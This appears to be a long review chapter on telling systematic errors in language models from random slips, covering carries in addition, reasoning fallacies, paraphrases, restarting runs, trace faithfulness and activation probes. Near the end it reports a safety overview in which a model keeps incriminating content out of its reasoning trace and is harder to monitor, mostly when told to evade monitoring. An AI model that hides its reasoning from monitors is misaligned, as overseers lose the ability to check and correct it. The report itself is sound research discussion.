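In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) fitted rules to the errors that language models make in addition. They gave each model 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, and retested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. Every model without code fell well below 100% accuracy on longer numbers. Even when Gemini could run code, it sometimes didn't, or copied the result wrongly.

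Two rules explained most of the errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as though one of them had been shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the second number shifts one place to the right, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues tried every shift of up to 10 places in either direction, and counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if its first six digits matched those of one of the shifted sums. They compared only six digits because models tend to make further errors as they write out an answer. There are 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.

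The other rule covers errors in carrying, which the team called close carries. A column that sums to 10 produces a carry, but one that sums to 9 doesn't. The test compares the model's answer with the correct one from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. If that digit is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, the model carried when it shouldn't have, as in 39 for 10 + 19. If the digit is one too low and the column to its right sums to 10, the model failed to carry, as in 20 for 11 + 19.

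This test is easier to pass by luck. About a fifth of columns sum to 9 or 10, so a slip that made a random digit one too high or one too low would pass about one time in ten. The observed errors were much more concentrated than that. Bie and colleagues plotted how far off each first wrong digit was against the sum of the next column, and the two combinations that define a close carry were far more common than any others.

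Some answers fit more than one description, so the team applied the tests in a fixed order. It first removed runaway answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct one, then looked for misalignments, and then for close carries. Everything left over went into a category called "other". The order made little difference, since only 543 of nearly 18,000 answers that fitted either rule fitted both. The share of errors explained varied a good deal between models:

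| Model | Developer | Errors that fit misalignment or a close carry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made mostly misalignments. The team seems to have found both rules by looking at the same answers it then classified. With two simple rules and thousands of errors, overfitting is probably not a serious problem. But the rules are less strict than a pupil's bug, since they have to match only the beginning of an answer or its first wrong digit, and neither predicts which additions will go wrong.

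For close carries, Bie and colleagues then tested a prediction about where the errors fall. They assumed that a model fails at each close carry independently with probability $p$, so it gets an addition with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 2%, an addition with 15 close carries goes wrong 26% of the time. They selected problems with exactly 15, which typically had about 75 digits, and set $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate. They then tested the prediction that a model gets exactly $i$ close carries right before its first error with probability $p(1-p)^i$. The overall error rate couldn't serve as a test because $p$ had been fitted to it. The match was often close, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

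These errors are systematic, like the carry that goes missing 30% of the time, because they recur in columns that sum to 9 or 10, although the team describes them as largely independent random failures. A long addition with no such columns should therefore be less prone to error than a shorter one with many.

Misalignments seem to depend partly on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both appear to encode digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to encode each digit separately, usually shifted by one. GPT-5, which also uses groups of three, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

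In an earlier and more direct test of the effect of tokens, Singh and Strouse (2024, *Tokenization counts*) asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to add seven- to nine-digit numbers. That model grouped digits in threes from the left, so it received 8302080 as 830, 208 and 0. When the sum had more digits than either number, its accuracy fell to 8.25%. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

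The wrong fourth digit was fairly haphazard, so this rule predicts the place of the error but not the value. That is less than VanLehn required of a bug, but slips would be very unlikely to affect the same digit in hundreds of different problems. The argument depends on the variety of problems, because Singh and Strouse ran the model at temperature 0, where repeating a single problem would have shown nothing.

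They then added commas to the numbers, as in 8,302,080, which makes the model group digits from the right, as people do. On a mixed set of problems, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Unusual separators such as # worked about as well when they grouped the digits from the right, which suggests that commas didn't help merely because they are familiar. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces, which counts against the explanation that extra tokens help by giving the model more computation before it answers. Accuracy also showed no clear trend with the number of carries, as it would if the model failed when there were many of them. The results are out of date for current models, but the design is worth copying because each control removes one competing explanation.

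### Fallacies that people also commit

An investigator can take the rules from an existing theory instead of deriving them from the errors. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, a psychological theory of how people draw conclusions. According to the theory, people treat a premise with several possibilities as a question, and treat new information as a hint about the answer. They keep the possibility that best matches the hint and may drop the others too soon.

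For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an experiment that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people said yes. It does not follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. But Sally's king matches the first possibility, in which Mary has an ace, and people forget the second.

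The theory is precise enough for a program to compute its predictions. The team generated 400 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, removed 17 that failed a check, and gave the remaining 383 to 38 models. The problems used invented settings, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, so that a model could not rely on remembered facts. Each problem ended by asking what, if anything, follows. GPT-4.1-mini translated the answers into formal notation without seeing the premises, and software then checked whether each conclusion was valid and whether the theory predicted it.

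The fallacy rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that the theory predicted. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, tended to have higher fallacy rates. The rank correlation was ρ = 0.36 (p = 0.0265), where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Accuracy on the problems averaged 40.6% and had no correlation with the rating.

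Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's rating and predicted fallacies as a share of all its answers, so the study doesn't show that better models commit more human fallacies. Only the makeup of the errors changed. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), by two members of the same team, had earlier reported that human-like fallacious judgments rose from 18% in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4, but it tested only one company's models.

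The correlation is also modest. With a ρ of 0.36, the ordering by rating accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ordering by fallacy rate. The fallacy rate also needs a chance baseline, like the one in ten for the pupil's slips. The team kept only problems for which the theory predicts one definite conclusion, with no "or" in it. Stronger models might simply state more definite conclusions, and so match the predictions more often however they reason. Richardson and colleagues claim no mechanism, but they mention that stronger models may have learned from more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that training on human feedback may have made models' reasoning more alike.

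Their most useful experiment for diagnosis reversed the order of the premises. Order makes no difference to what follows logically, but it affects people's reasoning, as the theory predicts. After the reversal, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems on which it had committed a fallacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, and Gemma 3 27B 20%. Some of those answers would have changed on a second run anyway, so the team's comparison of fallacy rates in the two orders is better evidence. The difference was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Random slips would be equally likely in either order, so for those models at least part of the error depends on how the problem is presented.

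### When only the wording changes

A paraphrase changes the input but not the correct answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used paraphrases to divide wrong answers to factual questions into those that another wording corrects and those that no wording corrects. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without giving them access to documents or the web. For each question they used 30 paraphrases, several versions of the instructions and five sampling settings. To check that the paraphrases contained no hints, they confirmed that, on average, the paraphrases made the correct answer no more probable than the original question did.

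If the model answers the original question wrongly but gets it right under any of the other conditions, Kim and colleagues call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer two, although they know it was Noah's ark. If none of the model's answers is right and none expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If none is right but at least one expresses doubt, they count the error separately and do not treat it as a hallucination.

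Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that persist, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. The two meanings are nearly opposite, but they overlap because Kim and colleagues require only that the model is never right. A model that names a different wrong birthplace for an obscure chemist each time would be confabulating under both definitions, but one that always names the same wrong birthplace would be confabulating only under Kim and colleagues' definition.

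With instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors went away under some other condition, 36% persisted, and 2% came with an expression of doubt. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell to 4% and the share with an expression of doubt rose to 32%. So most of the persistent errors were on questions where the model would express doubt at least once if the instructions allowed it.

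The division also helped predict which remedies would work. Methods that use a model's uncertainty to detect and correct errors corrected, on average, about 30% of the wording-dependent errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination. About 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had never tried another wording, instruction or sampling setting.

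The team recommends about 10 paraphrases, since labels based on 10 agreed well with labels based on all 30. Some questions will still end up in the wrong group. Gemma answered the typical wording-dependent question correctly under only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama under only 13%. At 13%, if the paraphrases succeed or fail independently, the chance that none produces the correct answer is 25% with 10 paraphrases and 1.5% with 30. Testing more conditions can only move errors out of the persistent group, so Kim and colleagues treat the measured share of persistent errors as an upper bound.

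When guessing is easy, counting a single success as proof of knowledge can credit a model with knowledge it lacks. On a yes-or-no question, a model that knows nothing would almost certainly get at least one of 10 paraphrases right. Even on harder questions, a correct answer to a paraphrase may come from a lucky sample instead of the new wording. An investigator can check by running the original question as many times as all the paraphrases combined. If the model is right in 2 of 20 runs on the original and 2 of 20 runs spread over the paraphrases, the wording probably made no difference. If it is right in none of the original runs but 15 of the paraphrase runs, the original wording is a likely cause of the errors.

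An error that disappears under a paraphrase can still be systematic. Adding commas to the numbers, which doesn't change their sum, removed most of GPT-3.5's fourth-digit errors. Kim and colleagues' test would therefore classify these errors as semantic illusions. Yet when the numbers had no separators, the errors recurred in over 90% of the additions whose sum had more digits than the numbers being added. A flawed procedure can fail only on questions written a certain way, so an investigator who finds a wording that works should try the failed wording on other problems before calling the error a slip.

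## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Repeating or rewording a question can show that an error recurs, but not where in a run it starts. Many models write dozens or hundreds of sentences before they answer, and the error may begin in any of them. An investigator who finds the step where it began can see what kind of step it was and test whether the model usually gets it right.

### When every step can fail

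The simplest model of slips extends Bie and colleagues' assumption about carries to any chain of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and any failure spoils the result, a task of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. If $p$ is 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, even though the procedure is sound and no step is difficult.

A model could also score 37% because it always solves 37% of the problems and never solves the rest, which perhaps need a technique it hasn't learned. An investigator can't tell these two cases apart from one run per problem, but can by running each problem ten times. If the failures are independent slips, only about 1% of the problems will have the same result in all ten runs. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, every problem will. Most real tests probably fall in between, so the investigator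 should look at the success rate on each problem as well as the average.

The formula also gives the longest task a model can finish at a chosen success rate $s$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and raising $p$ to 0.999 extends that to 693 steps. A small improvement per step can therefore look like a new ability on long tasks, although the model has only become less likely to make a mistake at each step.

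### Giving the model the plan

An error on a long problem may come from a bad plan, a missing fact or a slip in carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues removed the first two causes by supplying the plan and the facts. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct totals are 40 and then 25.

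The models tested were several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructed to answer without a reasoning trace. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error.

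Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly. If the total should be 25 but the model has written 26, and the next number is 10, 36 counts as correct. If they had scored turns against the true total, one wrong total would have made every later turn look like a new failure.

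This design rules out a wrong plan as the cause of errors, but the remaining errors aren't necessarily one-off slips. A model that often drops carries would also fail at this task, and its errors would be systematic. An investigator could check for this by sorting the incorrect turns according to the numbers involved, as Bie and colleagues did with the columns of long additions.

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 openly available models on written procedures of varying length. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and each step combines two earlier results, for example by dividing the fourth result by the second. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

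Accuracy falls sharply on longer procedures, but much less than the independent-step model predicts. An accuracy of 63% on five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate a 95-step procedure would succeed about 0.02% of the time. The gap is probably because the averages combine very different models and tasks. Two of the models did badly at every length, and accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some combinations of model and task probably stayed fairly accurate on long procedures, while others failed within the first few steps. Panda and colleagues ran each problem only once, at temperature 0, so their data can't show which problems a model would solve reliably.

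Longer procedures also led to failures other than wrong arithmetic. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, and models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. A model that regularly stops early on long procedures has a systematic flaw, even if its arithmetic is correct. Accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could depend on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones. The study left out commercial frontier models, so it doesn't show how steep the decline is for them.

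### How one error leads to more

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for why a model gets worse at a task that doesn't get harder. The growing input might itself lower accuracy, or the model's earlier errors might make later ones more likely. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of those wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

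Both explanations were partly right. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors will probably contain more of them.

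Self-conditioning can make a single slip look systematic. Suppose a model makes its first error at turn 12 of 100 and then gets a third of the remaining turns wrong. A reader of that transcript will find about 30 errors of the same kind and may reasonably suspect a flawed procedure. In another run, the model might make no error until turn 60. The 30 errors aren't independent, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 errors from separate runs. Applying the chance calculation for the pupil who swaps digits to these errors would give a badly misleading result.

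Comparing the first error in each of many runs is safer. If the first errors fall at unrelated turns and involve unrelated numbers, they are probably slips. The investigator can also correct the first error in a run's history and let the model continue from there. If most of the later errors disappear, the first one caused them.

Self-conditioning is itself systematic, though, because it recurs on long histories that contain errors. It needs a different remedy from bad addition. Removing earlier turns from the input reduced the effect, while telling the model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic multi-step tests, including a simulation of online shopping.

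By contrast, when Qwen3 models wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their further training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because each turn's input omitted the earlier traces, so the model worked on the new turn mostly afresh. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covered only Qwen3.

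Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a reasoning trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If its steps were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and their successors can probably go further.

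### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Rewriting a history works well when the correct value at every turn is known. On an ordinary problem, the model's token probabilities may hint at where the run went wrong, because a near-tie between tokens shows that the model was uncertain.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used five measures of this uncertainty, including the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and the maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens of a trace, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole trace. For each length, a simple classifier used the ten numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, which is high when it finds most of the failures with few false alarms.

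In some cases the score rose as the classifier received more of the trace, then peaked and fell, so the first few hundred tokens predicted failure better than the whole trace. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern committed failure and the peak the commitment point. On their interpretation, the model commits to a wrong path early, and its later uncertainty reveals little about whether the answer will be right. In other cases the score kept rising to the end of the trace, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty.

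They examined 23 configurations, most of them one model on one set of questions, and classed 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. They report that the predictions held in 20 of the 23, but that count overstates the evidence. In all 14 committed configurations an early part of the trace beat the whole trace, but they were classed as committed partly because of that result. Six of the nine persistent configurations showed the opposite result, as predicted, but the chance of getting six or more heads in nine coin tosses is about a quarter. The team also chose the best early window from several, which made a positive result by chance more likely.

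The early window's advantage was also small, at 0.013 in PR-AUC (on a scale from 0 to 1) when pooled over the configurations. A few cases are more convincing, such as Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, where the confidence interval excluded zero. The method applies mainly when a model fails on 15% to 60% of the questions, and it needs token probabilities, which Anthropic did not provide for its Claude models at the time. It also describes a model's failures on a whole set of questions, so it can't label a single wrong answer.

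A committed failure isn't necessarily systematic. One unlucky token can send a run down a wrong path that most other runs avoid. Thoria and colleagues argue that a committed model can repeat the same wrong answer across runs, which makes agreement between runs misleading. Their own test offers little support for this. They ran three models 15 times on each of a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement between runs had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for single-run uncertainty. Agreement was the much better predictor for all three models, including the one they had classed as committed.

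### Restarting from each step

A more direct way to find the decisive step is to restart the run from different points. The investigator keeps the text up to a chosen point and has the model continue from there many times. If 80% of the continuations that start just before a sentence succeed, but only 10% of those that start just after it do, that sentence is the main reason the run failed.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At each position, they tried up to ten tokens that the model gave at least a 5% probability, and drew 30 continuations from each. A token is a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative greatly changes the outcome.

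In one example, the question required the name of an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. From then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Measuring the model's confidence in its answer only at the end of the text would have missed how uncertain it had been at the start.

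Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions per task for such sudden changes. They found at least one in 63% of the questions that involved joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of those on mathematics and general knowledge, and none of those on coin flips. Some changes occurred at tokens that seem trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

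Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't fully explain the error. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, and then wrote 9.8. It had given the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%. This looks like a copying slip, but the model may tend to write 9.8 whenever the true value is close, because 9.8 m/s² is the familiar acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface. An investigator could test this with similar problems whose answers are 9.1, 9.4 or 10.2.

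Reasoning traces are often too long to test at every token. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse one fairly short answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted runs at each sentence instead. They drew 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that began just before it, then compared the final answers. From the second set, they counted only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They use the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an unusually large influence.

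One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit takes only three, and the correct answer is 19. As the model pursued its first idea, the share of continuations that reached 19 fell. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply.

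An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, would have missed this. After the 13th sentence, the model still gave the wrong answer because it hadn't yet done the conversion. Across 20 traces, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. This suggests that an investigator who checks only the arithmetic may miss the step that decided the outcome, though the sample is small and comes mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model.

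Once the restarts have located a step, the binary example also shows how to test whether the error was systematic. The flawed rule "four binary digits for each base-16 digit" gives 20 for 16666, where the correct answer is 17, but it gives the right answer for 96666, because 9 needs all four binary digits. If the model makes the predicted errors on a set of such numbers, the step came from a flawed procedure, but if it handles them correctly, the step was probably a slip.

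Restarts work best on errors that occur in only some runs. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved in 25% to 75% of runs, so a bad step could lower the success rate. If a model fails in every run, the success rate is zero at every step, and the investigator learns only that the cause was present from the start. Results can also be hard to interpret when any one of several steps would have been enough to cause the error, because replacing just one of them leaves the error in place.

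### Changing one stage at a time

A model's next token depends on more than the text it has already written. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) separates a run into seven stores, which he calls tapes after the memory tapes of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. They hold the raw input, the token history, the rules for encoding text as tokens, the network's parameters, its activations, the scores together with the chosen token, and the readable output. The scheme is meant to let researchers change one tape at a time and see whether the error rate changes.

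Suppose a model miscounts the letter r in "carrier", which has three. Boman proposes four kinds of change, which would apply to this example as follows:

| What the investigator changes | Example | What a lower error rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | Supply different tokens that spell the same word | The way the word is divided affects the count |
| Activations | Replace the activations at one layer and position | That part of the computation affects the count |
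| Choice of token | Keep the scores, but always take the top one | Random sampling caused some of the errors |
| Generated history | Insert a correct letter-by-letter spelling | The model can count better once the letters are in the text |

For each change, Boman defines the system's sensitivity as the difference between two error rates:

$$\Delta_j = \text{error rate normally} - \text{error rate with stage } j \text{ changed}$$

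When Singh and Strouse added commas to GPT-3.5's numbers, $\Delta$ was about 0.22. By Boman's standard, the commas changed more than the encoding, because they also altered the text. Giving the model different tokens for the same text would be a cleaner test, but many commercial services don't allow it.

Experiments that change the history also need controls. Boman suggests comparing the effects of inserting a correct trace, a trace with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text helps as much as the correct trace, the model may be benefiting from the extra computation rather than the trace's content.

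Boman warns that a positive $\Delta$ doesn't identify a unique root cause. Inserting the spelling of "carrier" may compensate for a problem in the encoding, just as a calculator raises a pupil's marks whether she has a borrowing bug or is careless. Because $\Delta$ is an average, it can also hide an effect. If a change corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, $\Delta$ is zero even though the stage matters, so the investigator should record the result for each question. The paper reports no experiments. Its main contribution is to turn "a tokenization error" or "a reasoning error" into a claim that someone can test.

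### Whether the trace describes the procedure

Much of this work relies on the reasoning trace, but the trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways a trace can mislead. The model may produce an answer first and then write steps to justify it, or it may write steps that look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. In either case, the first wrong sentence in the trace may not be where the computation went wrong.

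*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for the first problem by cutting the trace short after each sentence and having the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same no matter how early the trace is cut, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. The test can mislead, as the binary-digit problem shows, because an early answer can also stay the same when the model hasn't yet reached the step that will change it.

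Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found misleading traces in response to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two in a separate run. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and wrongly answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

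The team tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, running each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the error matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of comparison. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. When the team drew many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

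How the traces varied matters more for diagnosing errors than these rates do. Models often cited different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question, or changed the standard of comparison. Someone reading the wrong answers one at a time might record a wrong date and an odd argument as unrelated slips. Comparing answers to the reversed questions reveals a shared tendency to answer yes, or no, to questions of a certain form.

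Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. Reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. In that case, the trace would be an accurate record of bad recall. However, they found that a model's activations partly encoded the bias before it began to reason, which counts against this explanation. They still treat their results as evidence about behaviour, not as a direct view of the computation.

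Unfaithful traces are less of a problem for the restart method than for simply reading the trace. The model takes its earlier text as input, so if replacing a sentence changes the final answer, that sentence influenced the answer even if it didn't accurately describe the model's reasoning. But restarts can't reveal a cause that never appears in the text. If a model leans towards "no" because of the form of the question, it will do so from every restart point, with a different justification each time.

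Some evidence suggests that traces are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in the trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that its traces misdescribe ordinary arithmetic. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace.

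The network's design may matter too. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, networks that pass their activations through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until none of a model's reasoning steps are readable. An investigator would then have only the activations to work with, and no intermediate sentences to restart the run from.

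## Reading the model's internal state

When a trace omits or misdescribes a step, an investigator can look for that step in the model's activations. Each layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produces 2,560 unlabelled numbers for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one quantity, such as a carry, from these numbers. Probing requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can probe only openly available models.

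### How to train and test a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model has the right carry when it adds. We run it on several thousand additions and save the activations $h$ from just before it writes a certain digit. We know the numbers, so we can label each example with its true carry. The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible carry $c$ a score, $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

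Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constants $b$ until the probe assigns high probability to the true carries. The model doesn't change. We then test the probe on additions we left out of its training.

Suppose the model answers 75 to 47 + 38. If the probe reads a carry of 1, the model computed the carry correctly and failed later. If it reads 0, the model failed earlier, when it should have computed the carry. This only works if the probe is reliable when the model answers wrongly, which needs a separate test. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a probe could be 95% accurate overall and still fail on every error. Failing to read a value is also only weak evidence that it is absent, since the activations may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

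*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes a small model trained from scratch on artificial word problems, in which each solution computes a series of quantities in a workable order. After each sentence of a solution, a probe read from the model's internal state whether a given quantity was both needed and ready to compute. The probe was 98% to 99% accurate over all quantities, but only 40% to 52% accurate on the first quantity that the model wrongly went on to compute. In roughly half of these failures, the error was therefore readable in the internal state before the model wrote any of the wrong step.

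The paper calls many of these mistakes systematic because they come from the model's internal state rather than from chance in sampling. This is a weaker claim than saying that they recur across a describable class of problems, since an internal state can be wrong on only one problem. A failure at a later step isn't proof of a one-off execution error either, because a model that computes every carry correctly and then always ignores it has a flawed procedure.

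### When the right value is present but the answer is wrong

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied failures of this later kind. They assigned a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to KEY1 and then "banana" to KEY2, with hundreds of tokens of filler after each. They then asked for the value of KEY1. To make the task harder, they repeated the competing word twelve times in the filler. In another task, they gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first. There were about 50 possible words, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

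With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the two-key questions correctly. In most of its errors, it gave a wrong word from the list. The team trained a linear probe on half of 800 trials and tested it on such errors in the other half. At the last layer, the probe recovered the correct word in 74% of them. That fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler. In the one-key task, it was 35% with 256 tokens and 12% with 512. The probe therefore recovered the correct word in most errors only in the easiest of the four settings.

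With 512 tokens of filler, the model answered none of the 800 two-key questions correctly, even though the probe could often read the right word. The failure came late in the computation, but it was systematic because it happened every time.

To look for the cause, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from a successful run into a failing one. The two runs had the same keys and words, but only the failing one had filler that repeated the competitor. The researchers compared the correct word's lead over its competitor in the two runs, then measured how much of the gap each copied layer closed. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The most helpful one closed 18% to 36% of the gap, depending on the model, so these layers influence the error, but no single one accounts for it.

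The team also restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, which shows that the model can do the task when the assignment is nearby. But the restatement also supplies the answer again, so the result doesn't show that the model had the value internally beforehand. The paper describes two useful controls, inserting an irrelevant statement and inserting the wrong word, but reports no results for either.

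Karim and colleagues open with a more familiar problem, counting the r's in "strawberry". The model kept a correct running count in its trace but gave a final answer of 6 in one long trace and 8 in a longer one. They think it reported a total for the whole trace, or for a recent part of it, instead of for the word. They didn't probe the activations in this task, so only the tasks with keys provide evidence of a readable but unused value.

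### Carries close to a threshold

Addition suits probing because an investigator can calculate every intermediate value. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found that probes could read both the model's answer and the correct one from its activations. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to explain how a model can represent both answers and still write the wrong digit.

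Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 additions of three 10-digit numbers. The model writes the sum from left to right, so at each digit it has to anticipate the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. They stopped each run at its first wrong digit, so no earlier error could have caused it.

The model never writes the carry down, but they could infer it from the wrong digit. Suppose the digits in a column sum to 13 and the true carry is 1, so the correct digit is 4. If the model writes 5, and it added the column correctly, it must have used a carry of 2. If it writes 3, it must have used 0. In general:

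$$\text{inferred carry} \equiv \text{digit written} - \text{column sum} \pmod{10}$$

The team did most of its analysis at the fifth digit, where 93% of 705 errors were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would produce.

The inference assumes that the model gets the column sum right. To check this, the team trained a probe to read the column sum and tested it on equal numbers of digits the model got right and wrong. The probe was 89% accurate, compared with under 4% for guessing. Even if it made no mistakes on the right digits, it must have been correct on at least about 79% of the wrong ones.

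They then sorted the errors by whether this probe had read the column sum correctly. For errors where it had, the activations lay close to a decision boundary, where the model scores two neighbouring digits almost equally. The activations for the other errors were scattered over more distant regions, and these errors seem to have one or more different causes.

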